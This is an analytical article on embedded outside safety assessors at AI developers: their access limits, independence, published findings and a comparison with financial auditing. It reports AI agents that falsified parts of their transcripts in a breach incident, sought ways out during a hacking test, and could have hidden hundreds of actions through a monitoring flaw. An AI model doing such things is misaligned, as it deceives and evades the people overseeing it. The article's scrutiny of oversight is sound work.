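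Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and similar faults, including whether they miss anything. This could be very useful, since OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the conditions. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

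The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since it would cover a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar danger in another internal model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. The committee can delay a launch, so the warning might still have an effect, but outsiders could not tell whether the committee had acted on it.

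Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, which may help OpenAI find faults during training. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and this seems right because the main readers of the findings are the researchers whose models Goodfire examines. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment to all outside assessors, whatever they find, though some decline it. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but an assessor who wants to come back still needs OpenAI's consent. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

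The second assessment may matter more than the first. OpenAI says it would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. An assessor with this information could ask, for example, why OpenAI released a model despite a worse score on self-harm conversations, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Approved staff and no Slack

Several people who had pressed for embedded assessors were disappointed by the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who led the search for the wiki posts, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which the company's staff discuss their work. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with colleagues on a list.

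Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to the team, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a manager has hidden something is unlikely to approach them on those terms, especially after OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

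One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face breach. He now calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Both have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also saw how it dealt with assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

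Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms may be justified, since reading training records and studying a model's internal workings require different access. OpenAI's final say is more worrying. It may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would harm OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, but Apollo can't easily check the reason for withholding a document without seeing the document.

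OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. It also said the assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Companies also fear that assessors could carry secrets to competitors. This fear is reasonable when a few organisations work for several developers, and it may justify supervised offices and company-owned laptops.

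The lack of standards justifies starting small better than it justifies the particular limits OpenAI chose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the ideas the company had published on 22 September. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine safety cases, including whether the evidence held up and whether staff had followed the conditions on which the argument depended. Yet thezvi finds that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will see records of how staff intervened in training, which may reveal part of the answer, but nobody is assigned to check, for example, whether responders now pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

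The new terms still improve on the old contracts by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can also say how redactions affect its conclusions. Readers who know what an assessor could not see are much less likely to mistake a narrow finding for a general assurance of safety.

### The first published findings

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

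CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in three weeks. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. The review is good evidence for letting outside assessors into companies, because two outside groups with access to the code found faults in a system OpenAI relied on to catch misbehaviour. But they assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

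OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to give the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Some secrecy is sensible when a report describes how to defeat a safeguard, but OpenAI could have kept the methods secret and still let the evaluators say how much it had removed. Apollo and Transluce have since obtained better terms for disclosing redactions.

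The November agreements are too recent to have produced findings. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks will run into January 2027. Apollo hasn't given a starting date, but its four months would end in mid-March if they began at the announcement.

### Why METR wants interviews as well as transcripts

METR proposes investigating an incident by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Each kind of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others.

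Transcripts are the best evidence of what an agent did, although agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of some transcripts. Explaining a human decision, such as the one on 27 June, requires asking the people on duty what they knew, whom they told and what they thought would happen if they stopped the test.

Interviews also help investigators find the right records. Von Arx says employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. An engineer who knew how OpenAI stored its runs could probably have pointed out the gaps in the Hugging Face investigators' first set of transcripts at the start.

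People forget, however, and they may protect themselves or their colleagues, so an investigator needs to compare what they say with dated messages and logs. This is one reason the lack of access to Slack matters. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This rule prevents Apollo from presenting office rumours as findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate, embarrassing account out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

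Studying the training conditions takes the most access. In October METR asked for code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Investigators could then run their own experiments, for example by repeating the hacking test without the tasks that no model had solved. If the agents stopped looking for ways out, the impossible tasks were probably an important cause. If they carried on, the investigators would look harder at what training had rewarded. Investigators can come up with such explanations by reading old transcripts, but they can't easily distinguish between them that way.

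METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than this. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models breached other organisations, which could show whether another developer will allow a broader assessment.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

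Accenture was already a business partner, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced their partnership in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore damage Accenture's relationship with a client and a product it has an interest in selling. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, they may find it easier to describe a serious fault as an area for improvement.

A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but the principle is sound and Accenture doesn't meet it. Anthropic might answer that a large consulting firm can supply more people than a small non-profit. The company acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits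 that would use their own money.

An assessor that takes no fee can still face questions about its independence. METR took no fee for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, and also said that it had studied whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it was aligned. Someone who read only that an independent body had assessed the model could easily miss that distinction.

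### How a financial auditor's position differs

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone can't disqualify an assessor. Auditors of American listed companies get most of their protection from the law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors to appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work, and makes it illegal for executives to mislead the auditor. By contrast, an assessor at OpenAI who receives an incomplete set of transcripts can complain and, under the newer agreements, tell the public.

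Auditors also have duties to people outside the company. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's management and board fail to deal with it, the board must report the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. If the board does not, the auditor must. Transluce's right to approach the board's Safety and Security Committee resembles the earlier steps of this procedure, but it does not extend to anyone outside the company.

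Financial auditors have reason to be careful because investors who lose money may sue an auditor that approved false accounts, and a public oversight board inspects audit firms and can punish them. People harmed by an AI system would probably find it much harder to sue an assessor that had missed a danger, particularly one that worked without pay under an agreement with the developer. But if assessors faced heavy liability, small non-profits might refuse the work, and the firms that accepted it might make only statements too cautious to be useful.

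The rules on auditors' conflicts of interest grew partly out of the collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other services. American law now forbids auditors to sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit or to have close business relationships with them, so a firm that ran a joint business group with a listed company could not normally audit its accounts. People who leave an audit team must also wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at the client. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which suggests a similar concern.

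The comparison with financial auditing has limits. Auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to develop, and OpenAI is right that embedded evaluations have nothing similar. Companies also ask AI assessors to look for failures that nobody has described yet, which is closer to investigating than to auditing. Few organisations can do this work, so very strict rules about past dealings might exclude the best of them. Apollo, for example, had done joint research with OpenAI on scheming before it agreed to assess the company's models. That experience makes the team more capable, and perhaps a little more inclined to trust the people it has worked with. A ban on other commercial business would still allow most research of this kind, but would rule out an arrangement like Accenture's.

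### From voluntary assessments to compulsory audits

Illinois has an audit law that will apply to AI developers from 2028. At the federal level, mandatory audits are still a proposal. Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, which would at least give auditors something definite to check. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific statement that can be tested against evidence and that should name the risks and conditions it covers. An auditor could compare such a claim with the company's records, much as a financial auditor compares a balance sheet with bank statements.

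Making audits compulsory would not by itself improve them. If a law required an audit but let the developer choose the auditor, the training run and the employees, a company could comply while offering terms no better than those of November 2026. A useful law would give auditors a right to the records and staff they consider relevant, and let a regulator quickly settle disputes over secrets. It would also have to specify who receives a serious finding and how soon. METR and Redwood finished their work on 11 August, and the public summary appeared ten weeks later. The delay may have given OpenAI time to repair the faults, but a regulator would have needed to know about them in August.

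Until such laws apply, access depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI can decline to expand an agreement after an unfavourable report, and an assessor that wants to return in 2027 knows this when it words its findings.
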